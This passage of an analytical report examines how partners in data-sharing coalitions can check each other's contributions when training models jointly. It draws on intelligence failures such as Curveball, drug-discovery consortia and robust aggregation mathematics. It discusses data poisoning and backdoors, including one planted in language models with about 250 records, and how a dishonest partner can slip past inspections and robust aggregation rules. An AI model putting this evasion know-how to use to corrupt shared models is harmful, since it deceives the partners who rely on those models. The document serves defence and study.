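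Dover (2020), in *Trust in Interstate Intelligence Sharing*, also treats trust as central to intelligence work, but he says much of it depends on rules. Five Eyes members trust each other to follow agreed protocols on who may pass what to whom. He also gives a reason for caution even among friendly governments. During the Cold War, a joint American and German operation used compromised cipher machines to read the messages of such governments, including NATO members.

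Trust helps explain why intelligence services share reports, but it is a weaker guide to whether a given report is true. Engineers who know each other might pass on a warning about a strange batch of data sooner than a formal process would. But E's engineers can only warn others about a problem they know about, and they may not know if an intruder has altered their records.

### Rules that protect suppliers and hinder checking

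Originator control requires a recipient to get the supplier's consent before passing information on or reusing it. Between states, it usually takes the form of the third-party rule, which forbids a government from giving one partner's intelligence to another. Byman writes that in the American system, the agency that produced the intelligence decides whether to release it to foreign governments, because it knows best what damage a leak would do. Just Security's *The Quiet Rebalance in Transatlantic Intelligence* compares such restrictions to valves that officers adjust daily to slow or narrow one flow without closing the whole system.

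Without these rules, many suppliers would share much less. But the rules also stop recipients from checking reports with each other. Suppose E sends B a report that B doubts, and C has a source who could confirm or refute it. B cannot show C the report unless E agrees, and E has good reason to refuse if the report is false. B may not even know that C has received the same report. Japan and South Korea had this problem until 2016. Each shared intelligence with the United States, but had to send anything relevant to the other through Washington. One foreign official told Byman that the United States had labelled information from his own country's service as not releasable to foreigners.

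Access to raw material makes checking much easier. A former intelligence official told Byman that it lets agencies "check each other's homework". Checking is harder for South Korea, which collects little intelligence of its own. According to a 2016 study that Byman cites, 85% of its signals and imagery intelligence on North Korea came from the United States. Some South Koreans claim that Washington knowingly gave them a false report that North Korea had sold nuclear material to Libya, when the real supplier was Pakistan. Seoul finds such claims hard to test, and the worry about being misled contributed to its decision to build up its own signals intelligence.

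Suppliers are even more cautious in larger groups. Byman quotes the scholar Jennifer Sims, who argues that the least trusted member generally determines the quality of the exchange. If A to D admit a sixth partner that they suspect of leaking, each may start to withhold its best records. A data room, such as the one Ukraine has opened to Britain, avoids some of this problem because the system itself enforces originator control.

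### Curveball

The best-known failure of this kind involved an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who claimed that Iraq was producing biological weapons in mobile facilities. Germany's intelligence service handled him and passed his claims to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. The DIA circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

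The Germans would not let American officers question him. They said he refused to talk to Americans and, on several occasions, that he spoke no English. An American officer met him once, in May 2000, to look for medical evidence of a weapons accident he had described. The evidence was inconclusive, but the officer noticed that the man spoke excellent English.

The DIA unit that handled the source's reports saw itself as a conduit and left analysts to judge his credibility. The analysts could check only whether his story was consistent and technically feasible, and it was. When images of one site showed a wall across the route his mobile units supposedly took, the analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. A second foreign service told the CIA in April 2002 that it believed much of his story, but that some of his behaviour was typical of a fabricator.

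In October 2002, US intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. They attributed the claim about mobile production to multiple sources, but apart from Curveball there were only three, and each had provided one report. One of the three later recanted. The DIA had declared another a fabricator in May, but it never withdrew his report, and analysts began using it again in July.

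At about the same time, a representative of the German service warned a senior CIA officer over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator, and said the service would deny this if asked officially. In December the service again refused access to him but agreed that the United States could use his claims in public. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented those claims to the UN Security Council in February 2003. After the invasion, investigators found no evidence of mobile weapons production, and in May 2004 the CIA withdrew Curveball's reports.

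The two governments disagree about who was at fault. Joschka Fischer, then Germany's foreign minister, thought that his country had passed on its doubts and that the Americans had inflated the source's importance (Kundnani, 2011). He felt that Germany could not withhold relevant information from a NATO ally. John McLaughlin (2005), a former deputy director of the CIA, replied to the official American inquiry that the CIA should have put the lunchtime warning into a formal notice at once and withdrawn some or all of the reports. The officer who received the warning said that he had later repeated it to McLaughlin in person, but McLaughlin did not remember this.

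The Curveball case does not fit Walsh's picture of a sender that lies to steer its partner's policy, because Germany opposed the war that Curveball's claims helped to justify. Tuinier and colleagues cite the case to show that a reliable partner can defect without wanting to. Dover blames the reliance on another country's vetting, together with the wish to publish the claims. E could put A to D in the same position by contributing records bought from a company that the other partners cannot question. A check for plausible values would miss well-made inventions, just as the analysts missed Curveball's.

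### The Niger reports

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign service gave the CIA three reports about an alleged sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. One included the purported "verbatim text" of an agreement for 500 tons. In September 2002, the British government published its own claim that Iraq had sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa. The next month, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome documents about the alleged sale. In January 2003, President George W. Bush cited the British claim in his State of the Union address. To anyone following the story, these could have looked like several separate confirmations.

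The International Atomic Energy Agency recognised the documents as forgeries as soon as it saw them. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA then concluded that the three earlier reports were based on the same forgeries, and withdrew the reports in April 2003. The documents were the source of the reports they had seemed to support. This is circular reporting, in which one claim arrives by several routes and the recipient counts it as new evidence each time. State Department analysts had questioned the documents in October 2002, so the CIA could have discovered the problem months earlier by examining them.

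The British claim may have been sounder. Lord Butler's official review found that Britain had credible intelligence from several sources that Iraqi officials had tried to buy uranium in Niger in 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merit Seen in Claims That Iraq Sought Uranium*. But the published claim did not identify those sources, so outside readers could not tell whether it was independent of the forgeries.

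Independence matters because copies of a report add no new evidence. Suppose a report is three times as likely to arrive if its claim is true as if it is false. Starting from even odds, one report raises the probability that the claim is true to 75%. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 27 and raise the probability to about 96%, while three copies of one report leave it at 75%.

The same mistake happens automatically when a model is trained on pooled data. Suppose E gave B and C 10,000 records about a border region some years ago, and all three now contribute them. The training program counts every copy in full, so if the pool holds 20,000 other records about that region, E's version makes up 60% of the total, compared with 33% if it appeared only once. Three partners, two of them honest, would also appear to support E's version.

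An operator with access to the whole pool can easily find exact copies. Copies are harder to find if B has translated its set or changed the labels, and in federated learning nobody can compare the partners' records directly. Originator control makes detection harder still if E's original terms forbid B and C to say where they got the data. A coalition could require every contributor to disclose at least whether it collected its records itself, since A to D otherwise cannot know how many independent sources they have.

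### Allied trust in 2025 and 2026

Walsh's theory requires the dominant state to reassure its partners that it will not exploit its position. By late 2025, several close allies of the United States had begun to doubt this. In October, the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services said they now decided case by case what to share with Washington and sometimes withheld information. They worried about the politicisation of intelligence and human rights violations, according to DutchNews' *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US* (2025). Meanwhile, their services were exchanging more intelligence, including raw data, with a group of European partners.

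Britain and Canada reportedly stopped sharing intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean late that year because they believed American strikes on the boats violated international law. They were worried about how the United States would use accurate information. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) also describes fears that the United States was withholding information. The United States had paused and then resumed intelligence support for Ukraine, and Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, allegedly ordered American agencies to withhold details of the Russia-Ukraine peace talks.

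Allies cannot easily punish a partner they depend on, so many are trying to depend on it less. By September 2026, Sweden's parliament had approved the legal changes needed for a new civilian foreign intelligence agency, and Japan was creating a centralised intelligence body. Some Australian experts wanted a classified audit of their country's reliance on Washington. The Atlantic Council's earlier article *By alienating its intelligence partners, the US risks losing more than trust* warned that unpredictable American behaviour could erode partners' commitment.

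Just Security's article describes the transatlantic system as "under strain, not in free fall", and notes that European services still rely on American collection they cannot quickly replace. These services also restricted cooperation after earlier disputes, such as those over secret CIA detention and surveillance, without ending it.

Banco and Landay (2026), in *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, report that intelligence sharing with Congress and across the federal government had also slowed and temporarily stopped at times, according to eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter. A state whose agencies withhold information from each other cannot credibly promise its allies that it has told them everything. Likewise, a ministry that signs a training coalition's agreement cannot credibly promise full disclosure if other parts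 of its government hold the data.

### Where the comparison with training data fails

An analyst reads a report before anyone acts on it, and can doubt it, ask for more evidence or attach a warning. The CIA could also withdraw the Niger and Curveball reports because each was still a separate document with a known supplier. Withdrawal does not always work, as the reuse of the declared fabricator's report shows, but investigators could still trace the claim to him.

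Training has no comparable stage. If A to D doubt some of E's data, they can exclude it or give it less weight before training. If they learn after training that 10,000 of E's records were false, the effect is already spread through the model's parameters, and removing it is a hard technical problem. Tian and Rizoiu found that further training on corrected records may not undo all the damage.

Originator control is also much weaker for a jointly trained model. An intelligence supplier can decide who sees each report, but everyone who receives a copy of the finished model also receives whatever it learned from E's data. E therefore has to settle who may hold the model, and for what purposes, before contributing anything.

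A coalition can train one model with E's records and another without them, then compare how the two behave. Intelligence services had no equivalent way to rerun the debate of 2002 without Curveball and see what the analysts would have concluded. The comparison requires a second training run and will reveal only the differences that the partners think to test for.

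## How working data consortia check contributions

Training a second model without E's records to measure their effect is expensive, so most coalitions would rather check the data before training. Published accounts of working consortia describe thorough checks on software security and data format, but contain very little about anyone other than the supplier checking whether the data is accurate.

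### MELLODDY's security audit

MELLODDY was a European project in which ten drug companies, including Novartis, Bayer and AstraZeneca, jointly trained models for three years, until 2022. The models predict how small molecules act on biological targets and how toxic they may be. The companies trained them on decades of laboratory test (assay) results, which they treat as trade secrets. The data included more than 2.6 billion data points on over 21 million molecules (*MELLODDY*, 2022). Only about 100 million of these data points were main measurements (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*, 2022). Most of the rest came from bulk screening, which tests each compound at a single concentration.

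Each company prepared its data on its own premises, following a manual that all of them had approved. Its staff chose which assays to include and converted the units. A shared program then standardised the chemical structures, checked whether the measured values were plausible and dropped assays with too few results. Before the data went onto the platform, the company removed the original structures and the names of the assays and their targets. Each assay appeared on the platform as a numbered column, and only the company that owned it could tell what it measured.

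An outside security firm, Cirosec, audited the whole MELLODDY platform. Each company's own experts then went over the findings and the code, and every partner signed off. After that, at least three of the companies had to review any change to the code before it went live. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the official project report on the EU's research site, adds that the auditor applied industry standards for IT and data security. In a coalition like the five-partner example, such an audit would protect the secrets of A to D from E, but it would not test whether E's measurements were right. Neither account of MELLODDY mentions anyone outside a company checking that company's measurements.

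The designers had considered poisoning and set it aside. Oldenhof and colleagues argue that manipulated data can reduce the manipulator's accuracy more than the others', so a company that needs a good model has no real incentive to cheat. This argument is reasonable for general sabotage but less convincing for a backdoor, since Hu and colleagues found that poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. It also fails if the cheater can correct for its own distortion, as E could in the averaging game of Dorner and colleagues, and it does not cover honest mistakes.

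The model's structure gave some protection anyway. All ten companies trained a common part, the trunk, which turned a molecule into an internal description. Each company also had a private part, the head, which turned that description into predictions for its own assays. Because the companies' assays overlapped little, a false result from one company would train that company's head directly and affect the others only through the trunk. But the small overlap also meant that the other companies had few results of their own to compare it with.

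When training ended, each company received the trunk and its own head. It could then compare the joint model with one trained only on its own data and keep whichever did better on each assay. This gives a company an easy defence against a partner who makes the joint model worse than its own. It works less well against a partner who makes the joint model slightly less good than it could have been. The joint models were typically 4% better at classifying molecules as active or inactive, and no company could have known whether honest data from everyone would have made that 5%.

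The final models were also untested, because in the last phase of each run the companies trained on all their data and had none left for testing. They assumed these models would be better than the previous ones, which had used 80% of the data. If a contributor had saved its bad records for that phase, the shared model would not have been tested after training on them.

### Local validation in the OpenFold3 Initiative

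OpenFold3 is a model that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein together with a molecule bound to it. In the Federated OpenFold3 Initiative, AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda trained it further on more than 20,000 private structures, several thousand from each company. Apheris and the Columbia University laboratory that had helped develop the model ran the project, with Apheris supplying the software and coordinating the work.

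The five companies had prepared their structures under different conventions. According to Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*, they agreed on a shared format, which structures to include and a minimum quality, and then each validated its own data locally. They resolved discrepancies through technical discussions and tests at each site, because central inspection "wasn't an option". A company could join a training run only once its computers were ready, its installation had passed a check and its security team had approved. Otherwise it waited for the next run. These conditions check whether a partner is ready, so a dishonest partner could meet all of them.

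A shared specification is good at catching careless errors, such as a missing field or a structure whose atoms are impossibly close together. It is much less effective against a dishonest partner, who runs the checks and reports the results. Checks for physical plausibility are also not hard to pass when the partners are working with a model that generates plausible structures.

The results look strong, though the figures come from the vendor. Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* reports a test on 1,056 private structures held back from training. The joint model placed the molecule within two ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of its measured position 10 percentage points more often than the best public model tested. It led by 11 points on a measure of how well a model reproduced the contact between protein and molecule. It also beat every model trained on one company's data alone.

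This test is some evidence that the pooled data was mostly sound, since bad structures would probably have reduced the gain. But the test structures came from the same five companies. If one company had made a systematic error, its test structures would contain the error too, and a model that had learned the error would score better on them. Scoring each company's structures separately would help reveal such an error, because the model should do well on that company's structures and badly on the others'.

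In September 2026 the network announced a larger project, AISB Bind, with AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson as founders. It will use structures, measurements of binding strength and screening results to predict how tightly small molecules bind to their targets. These contributions will be harder to check, because a binding strength is a single number that depends on how the laboratory ran the test, and Oldenhof and colleagues note that drug companies typically do not share their assay protocols. Apheris also runs simulated attacks on finished models to see whether they leak members' data, but this again tests secrecy and relies on the suppliers to ensure their data are accurate.

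### What a visitor to Avengers Labs can verify

Ukraine's Defence Ministry is the only supplier of data to Avengers Labs, the Ukrainian data room that Britain joined in 2026. The ministry owns the 5 million battlefield frames, most of which come from DELTA, its combat-management system. In exchange, Britain provides access to its universities, researchers and technology companies, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology*. Denmark joined in November. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026), Denmark's defence AI centre may train its own models on the platform and use the results, but partners get no direct access to the dataset. B.T.'s *Forsvaret skal træne kunstig intelligens på ukrainske krigsdata* (2026) reports that Denmark and Ukraine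 also plan to develop models together for both armed forces.

The published checks all concern the companies that apply to train models. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* requires applicants to have no owners or managers with ties to Russia, no business there, no presence in occupied territory and no sanctions against them. The ministry describes the frames as annotated, meaning someone has marked what each one shows, but does not explain who checks the annotations.

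A visitor can train a model and see how it scores on the platform, but the score won't reveal labelling errors that the test frames share with the training frames. If annotators have often marked one type of armoured vehicle as another, a model that repeats the mistake will look accurate until somebody tests it on other images. Few of Ukraine's partners have large collections of their own from a modern battlefield. Britain should still build a small collection from exercises and equipment it can photograph itself, because a few thousand frames that Ukraine did not label would be enough to expose an error like this.

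The visitors' best assurance is that Ukraine depends on the same data. Its forces use a detection system trained on the dataset, so bad labels would hurt Ukraine first. The system processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and, by the ministry's figures, finds 70% of enemy targets. This argument is stronger than the similar one about MELLODDY, because an army at war soon notices when its targeting fails. But it holds only if visitors train on the same data Ukraine uses, and the version they receive is altered. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the ministry anonymises the data and delays its release to protect soldiers. Visitors cannot tell whether anything else has changed.

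How much this matters depends on the use. Antoniuk reports that the first British product from the partnership is meant to protect a military base from protesters and spies. Its operators can test it on site. But a defence source told Janes in August 2026 that Britain was also considering using the data for decision support and target identification, where a labelling error could get someone killed.

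### Swift's trial with artificial payments

Swift, the bank-owned cooperative that carries payment messages around the world, ran federated experiments with 13 banks in 2025. In one, a model learned to spot suspicious payments without the banks pooling their data. Swift reported that this model was twice as good at finding known frauds as a model trained at a single bank.

The trial used ten million artificial transactions as training data. It showed that the method can work, but no bank had to decide whether to believe another bank's fraud labels. Swift said a later phase would use real transactions, and banks will then face that decision. Banks may classify disputed payments differently, and a bank that has missed a lot of fraud has a reason to label less of it.

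Payments are in one respect easier to check than drug assays, because most cross-border payments have a different bank at each end and Swift carries the message between them. If E reports a fraudulent payment that never took place, neither the other bank nor Swift will have a record of it. Checking those records would not show whether a real payment was fraudulent, but it would make inventing payments risky.

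### The antivirus allegation

Antivirus companies have long exchanged suspicious files, partly through VirusTotal, a service that shows which companies' products flag a file as malicious. The exchange helps everyone detect new threats sooner, but one company's mistakes can also spread to its rivals.

In 2010 the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky openly demonstrated how a false verdict can spread between antivirus companies. It labelled ten harmless files as malicious, and within about ten days as many as 14 other companies had flagged them too. Kaspersky presented the experiment as a warning about firms that copied verdicts without doing their own analysis.

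In August 2015 Reuters published a more serious claim, which remains unproven. Two unnamed former Kaspersky employees alleged that the company had secretly doctored harmless files to look infected and fed them into the shared data, so that rivals' products would disable or delete important files on customers' computers. They said the campaign had lasted more than ten years, had peaked between 2009 and 2013, and had targeted Microsoft, AVG and Avast, among others. Kaspersky denied ever running such a campaign, called such conduct unethical and said it had been a victim of doctored files itself.

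There is stronger evidence that someone was doctoring files than there is of who did it. Dennis Batchelder, who headed Microsoft's research on malicious software, told Reuters that customers complained one day in March 2013 that Microsoft's antivirus product had quarantined a harmless printer file. His team took about six hours to find the cause, and later found thousands of altered files. They could do this because they had the files and could open them. In federated learning, Microsoft would have seen only that its model had started to make mistakes.

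The case also shows when MELLODDY's argument about incentives fails. Whoever doctored the files knew which ones were harmless and could keep its own product from flagging them, so the scheme harmed only competitors. Each company that copied a false verdict made it look better supported, much as reports based on the forged Niger documents seemed to corroborate them.

### What a random sample can catch

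Suppose 250 of E's 200,000 records are bad, about as many as it took to plant a simple backdoor in language models. If E lets an inspector read 1,000 of its records chosen at random, the sample will contain 1.25 bad records on average, but there is about a 29% chance that it will contain none. If the inspector instead draws the 1,000 from the whole pool of a million records, that chance rises to 78%.

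The inspector must also recognise a bad record on seeing it. If $N$ is the number of E's records, $B$ the number of bad ones, $n$ the size of the sample and $q$ the chance of recognising a bad record once drawn, the chance of missing everything is approximately

$$P_{\text{miss}} \approx \left(1 - \frac{q\,n}{N}\right)^{B}$$

The fraction $n/N$ is the chance that a given record is in the sample. Multiplying it by $q$ gives the chance that the inspector both draws a given bad record and recognises it. The exponent is $B$ because the inspection fails only if all $B$ bad records go undetected.

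| Chance of recognising a bad record | Sample of 1,000 | Sample of 5,000 | Sample of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29% | 0.2% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 53% | 4% | almost 0% |
| 10% | 88% | 53% | 8% |
| 1% | 99% | 94% | 78% |

*Chance that an inspector misses all 250 bad records among E's 200,000*

Sampling works well if the inspector always recognises a bad record, since checking about 2,400 records then gives a 95% chance of catching E. An inspector who recognises only 10% of bad records would need to check about 24,000 for the same chance. At one minute per record, checking a single partner would take ten weeks of full-time work.

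Even these figures are probably optimistic, because the formula treats each recognition as independent. If all 250 records use the same trick, an inspector who misses it the first time will probably miss it the tenth time. The recognition rate also depends on the kind of fault. A random string of characters at the end of a medical report is easy to notice, but spotting a wrong diagnosis may take a second doctor and the original scan. For slanted data, the rate may be zero, because the fault can lie in the records E left out.

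Sampling is therefore most useful against large-scale faults. If 5% of E's records are fabricated, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 50 of them, and even an inspector who spots only one in ten will almost certainly find some. But the inspector must choose the sample and must be sure that E trains on the same records it showed. Otherwise, E can show the inspector a clean dataset and contribute a different one.

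### Who should do the inspecting

MELLODDY and the OpenFold3 Initiative relied mainly on self-certification, in which each contributor checks its own data against agreed rules and declares that it passes. Self-certification costs little and reveals nothing to competitors, and it catches many ordinary errors when everyone runs the same checking program. It doesn't prevent deliberate cheating, because a dishonest contributor can falsely declare that its data passes.

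In peer inspection, the partners check each other's contributions. In MELLODDY, three companies reviewed each code change, but the partners did not inspect each other's data. Peers are the most likely to recognise a bad record, since a chemist at a rival company may see at once that a result is odd, but they are also the people E most wants to hide its data from. In a small group, B may also be reluctant to report E's errors if E will inspect B's records next.

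A neutral auditor avoids this rivalry. It can sign a confidentiality agreement, visit each partner's premises and report only whether the data passed. But auditors test what their clients ask them to test, and Cirosec's work at MELLODDY concerned security. A data auditor would need scientists who understand the assays or scans, and most of them work for the members or hope to. An operator such as Apheris, which calls itself "neutral by design", has no product that competes with its members' drugs, but it needs to keep its members, so it has little reason to accuse one of them.

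A dominant member can insist on inspecting the others, as the United States did with the Gehlen Organization, but nobody can then inspect the dominant member. Avengers Labs is an extreme case, because the dominant member supplies all the data.

For five equal partners, the best option is probably a neutral auditor whose specialists come from institutions that don't compete with any of them. The auditor would draw its own sample of each partner's records on that partner's premises and have at least two specialists read each sampled record separately. Local validation should come first, so that the specialists don't waste time on missing fields. By the arithmetic above, this would still give A to D only modest protection against 250 well-disguised records, but it would make large-scale fabrication dangerous for E.

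### Breach, exclusion and rights in the model

Inspections deter cheating only if partners who fail them face consequences. Published agreements cover ownership of the results in much more detail than these consequences. In the AISB network, the weights (the model's parameters) belong to the members who took part in the project that produced them. Its contracts separate what each company brought from what the project created. Companies join one project at a time, so the others can at least impose the mild sanction of leaving a partner they distrust out of the next one. Apheris does not publish what happens to a member who supplies false data.

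DESCA, a model contract that many EU research consortia adapt, is more explicit about breach. A partner in breach gets formal notice and normally 30 days to fix it. If it doesn't and the breach is substantial, the consortium's assembly can declare it a defaulting party and end its participation. The defaulting party then loses its rights to use the other partners' results, but they keep their rights to use its results. Under the same template, however, partners give no warranty that the information they supply is fit for its purpose. A coalition that adopted the template unchanged would struggle to show that bad data was a breach unless it could prove that E had broken some other duty. It should therefore add a warranty, for instance that the contributor has disclosed where its records came from and has not knowingly altered them.

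Governments have promised each other less. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* with Ukraine, signed in August 2026, mentions "joint assurance" of military AI and respect for each side's sovereignty over its data, but it states that it creates no legally binding obligations and sets out no procedure for a breach. The two governments will share the partnership's products with other allies only by mutual agreement, which amounts to originator control over the finished models. Companies that use Avengers Labs sign licences with Ukraine's Defence Ministry, under terms set by a government resolution of March 2026. Ukraine can presumably bar a company that breaks those terms, but would find it harder to recall a model that has already left the platform.

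Expulsion can also leak the expelled company's data. Oldenhof and colleagues report that an attacker who sees one company's update can tell with over 90% accuracy whether a given compound was in that company's data. MELLODDY's secure aggregation hid the individual updates, so a partner could learn at most that somebody had tested the compound. But if a single company leaves during training, the others can work out which compounds were in its data by comparing the combined updates from before and after it left. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest a contractual rule that companies may join or leave only in groups. A coalition that expelled E alone would break such a rule and expose E's trade secrets to the partners who had just voted against it. An honest company that foresaw this risk might refuse to sign any contract that made expulsion easy. The coalition could wait until training ends to expel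 E, but by then E's data would have shaped the whole model.

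## Limiting any one member's weight in training

A coalition that cannot safely expel E in the middle of training can still limit how far E moves the model in each round. In federated learning, the server can use robust aggregation, which replaces the average of the updates with a rule whose result a few extreme values cannot shift very far. The server can do this without knowing which partner is bad, or whether any partner is, but it has to see each update. This rules out ordinary secure aggregation, unless the server can use cryptography to apply the rule to hidden updates.

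These rules stop crude sabotage but do much less against a partner whose updates look like honest disagreement. A coalition of five also provides few honest updates to compare.

### Why averaging fails

Averaging the partners' updates places no limit on any one partner's influence. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single partner who knows the others' updates can make any weighted average come out at any value it likes. Suppose A to D send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.2 for one parameter, which average 1.05. If E wants the average of all five to be −3, it can send −19.2. Researchers call such a partner Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a participant that may behave in any way, whether out of malice or because its computer has failed.

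Federated averaging also weights each update by the record count its sender declares. If E claims 800,000 records when it has 200,000, its weight rises from 20% to 50%. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026), which proposes a design for hospitals that train together without a central server, criticises an earlier scheme for scoring members partly on dataset size and number of training passes, because other members can hardly verify either.

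The simplest fix is to give every partner equal weight, as the standard robust rules do. A hospital with 200,000 scans then has no more influence than one with 2,000, which the larger hospital may resent. A coalition that wants to keep weighting partners by how many records they hold could have an auditor count each partner's records, or cap the weight any partner can claim.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

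The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. If $x_{i,j}$ is the value that partner $i$ sends for parameter $j$, and there are $n$ partners, the server uses

$$u_j = \operatorname{median}(x_{1,j},\, x_{2,j},\, \dots,\, x_{n,j})$$

The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values and averages the rest, much as the LIBOR benchmark did with banks' interest-rate quotes. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gives it as

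$$u_j = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n}\sum_{x \in U_j} x$$

Here $\beta$ is the fraction that the server drops at each end, and $U_j$ is the set of values that remain.

Suppose E sends 9.0, so the five values in order are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 9.0. The plain mean is 2.64, far above anything an honest partner sent, while the median is 1.1. With $\beta$ at 20%, the trimmed mean drops 0.9 and 9.0 and averages the other three, which also gives 1.1.

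The median tolerates bad partners as long as they make up less than half the group, so up to two out of five, because the middle value then either comes from an honest partner or lies between the values of two honest partners. The trimmed mean tolerates as many bad partners as the number of values it drops at each end, which is one in this example. Dropping two at each end would leave only the middle value, which is the median.

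Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates instead of single parameters. It looks for the update with the closest neighbours. If $V_i$ is partner $i$'s full update and $f$ is the number of bad partners the coalition wants to tolerate, each update gets the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{i \to j} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

The sum covers only the $n - f - 2$ updates nearest to $V_i$. The server applies only the update with the lowest score.

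With five partners, one of them bad, each score covers two neighbours. For the single parameter above, A and B each score 0.02, C and D each score 0.05, and E scores about 123. Krum breaks ties in favour of the partner listed first, so it picks A's value, 1.0.

Krum compares each update only with its nearest neighbours because choosing the update closest to all the others would withstand one bad partner but not two. One of them could send an extreme update that shifts the centre of the group, and the other could send an update at the new centre, which would then be chosen. Leaving out distant updates removes the first partner's influence.

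Krum's original proof requires $2f + 2 < n$, where $f$ of the $n$ partners are bad, so a group of five can include only one bad partner. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) modifies the rule slightly so that it tolerates any number of bad partners below half, the most any rule can tolerate.

Now let E send 1.2, the same value as D. No rule rejects it, because an honest partner sent that number too.

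| Rule | Bad partners tolerated out of 5 | Out of 1,000 | Result if E sends 9.0 | Result if E sends 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 2.64 | 1.08 |
| Median | 2 | 499 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean, 20% dropped at each end | 1 | 200 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Krum, original version | 1 | 498 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

*The average of the four honest values is 1.05*

The median and trimmed mean are the same as when E sent 9.0, so E loses no influence over them by sending a less conspicuous value. The plain mean is closer to the honest average than the result of any robust rule. Krum does worst because D and E have now sent the same value. The distance between them is zero, which gives them the lowest scores, so Krum selects their value, the highest that any honest partner sent.

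An error of 0.05 or 0.15 in one parameter is small, but E can push in the same direction in every round and on every parameter. The honest partners' updates will pull the model back each time, which limits how far E can move it, but training will still settle somewhat away from where the honest data alone would have taken it.

Partner E can copy partner D's update only if it sees that update before sending its own. PoCQ prevents this by making every partner commit to its update before anyone reveals theirs. Exact copies then show up in a shared record. E can still make up a plausible value and send that.

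Using one partner's update and discarding four also wastes a lot of honest work, so Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. Engineers have preferred it for years because it performs better in tests, but no one proved it robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026).

When all honest partners draw their records from the same population, theory is encouraging. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) shows that training with the trimmed mean has an error of roughly this size, leaving out constants and slowly growing factors:

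$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{r}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{r\,n}}$$

The share of bad partners is $\alpha$, and each of the $n$ partners holds $r$ records. The first term is the damage the bad partners can do, and the second is the error that any sample of this size would have without them. For five partners with 200,000 records each, one of them bad, the terms are about 0.0004 and 0.001. More data per partner makes honest updates more alike, so E can deviate less without standing out. Partners in a real coalition, however, usually join because their data differ, which makes their honest updates less alike.

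### When honest partners differ

Suppose hospitals A to D each send 1.0 for some parameter and hospital E sends 2.0. E may be cheating, in which case the honest average is 1.0. But E may also be honest and the only hospital that treats a certain disease, so that its scans produce a different value, while D is cheating and has sent 1.0 to blend in. The honest average is then 1.25. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so any rule must give the same answer, and that answer will be wrong by at least 0.125 in one of them.

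Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, use a pair of scenarios like this to prove limits on training as a whole. They describe how much honest partners differ with two numbers, $G$ and $B$:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{H}} \lVert \nabla L_i(\theta) - \nabla L_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta) \rVert^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\lVert \nabla L_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta) \rVert^2$$

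Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of honest partners, $L_i$ is partner $i$'s loss, $L_{\mathcal{H}}$ is their average loss and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The left side measures how far the honest partners' gradients are from their average. $G$ limits the disagreement that remains at the best shared model, where the average gradient is zero. $B$ allows for more disagreement where the average gradient is large, as it often is early in training.

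No training method can guarantee a useful model unless the share of bad partners satisfies

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2 + B^2}$$

Even below that threshold, for a standard class of simple, bowl-shaped loss functions, a method can only guarantee an excess loss $\varepsilon$ on the honest partners' data of at least

$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \frac{f\,G^2}{8\mu\,\bigl(n - 2f - B^2 f\bigr)}$$

where $\mu$ measures how steeply the bowl curves. The number of records does not appear in this formula. Collecting more data therefore doesn't remove the error if the partners' populations really differ.

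The usual promise that a robust rule tolerates anything short of half applies only when $B$ is zero. As $B$ grows, a small coalition runs out of room first:

| $B^2$ | Share of bad partners must be below | Tolerable out of 5 | Tolerable out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 499 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 1 | 399 |
| 2 | 25% | 1 | 249 |
| 3 | 20% | 0 | 199 |
| 8 | 10% | 0 | 99 |

At $B^2 = 3$, a network of a thousand devices can have a guarantee against 199 bad ones, but a coalition of five cannot have one against E alone, because each partner is 20% of the membership.

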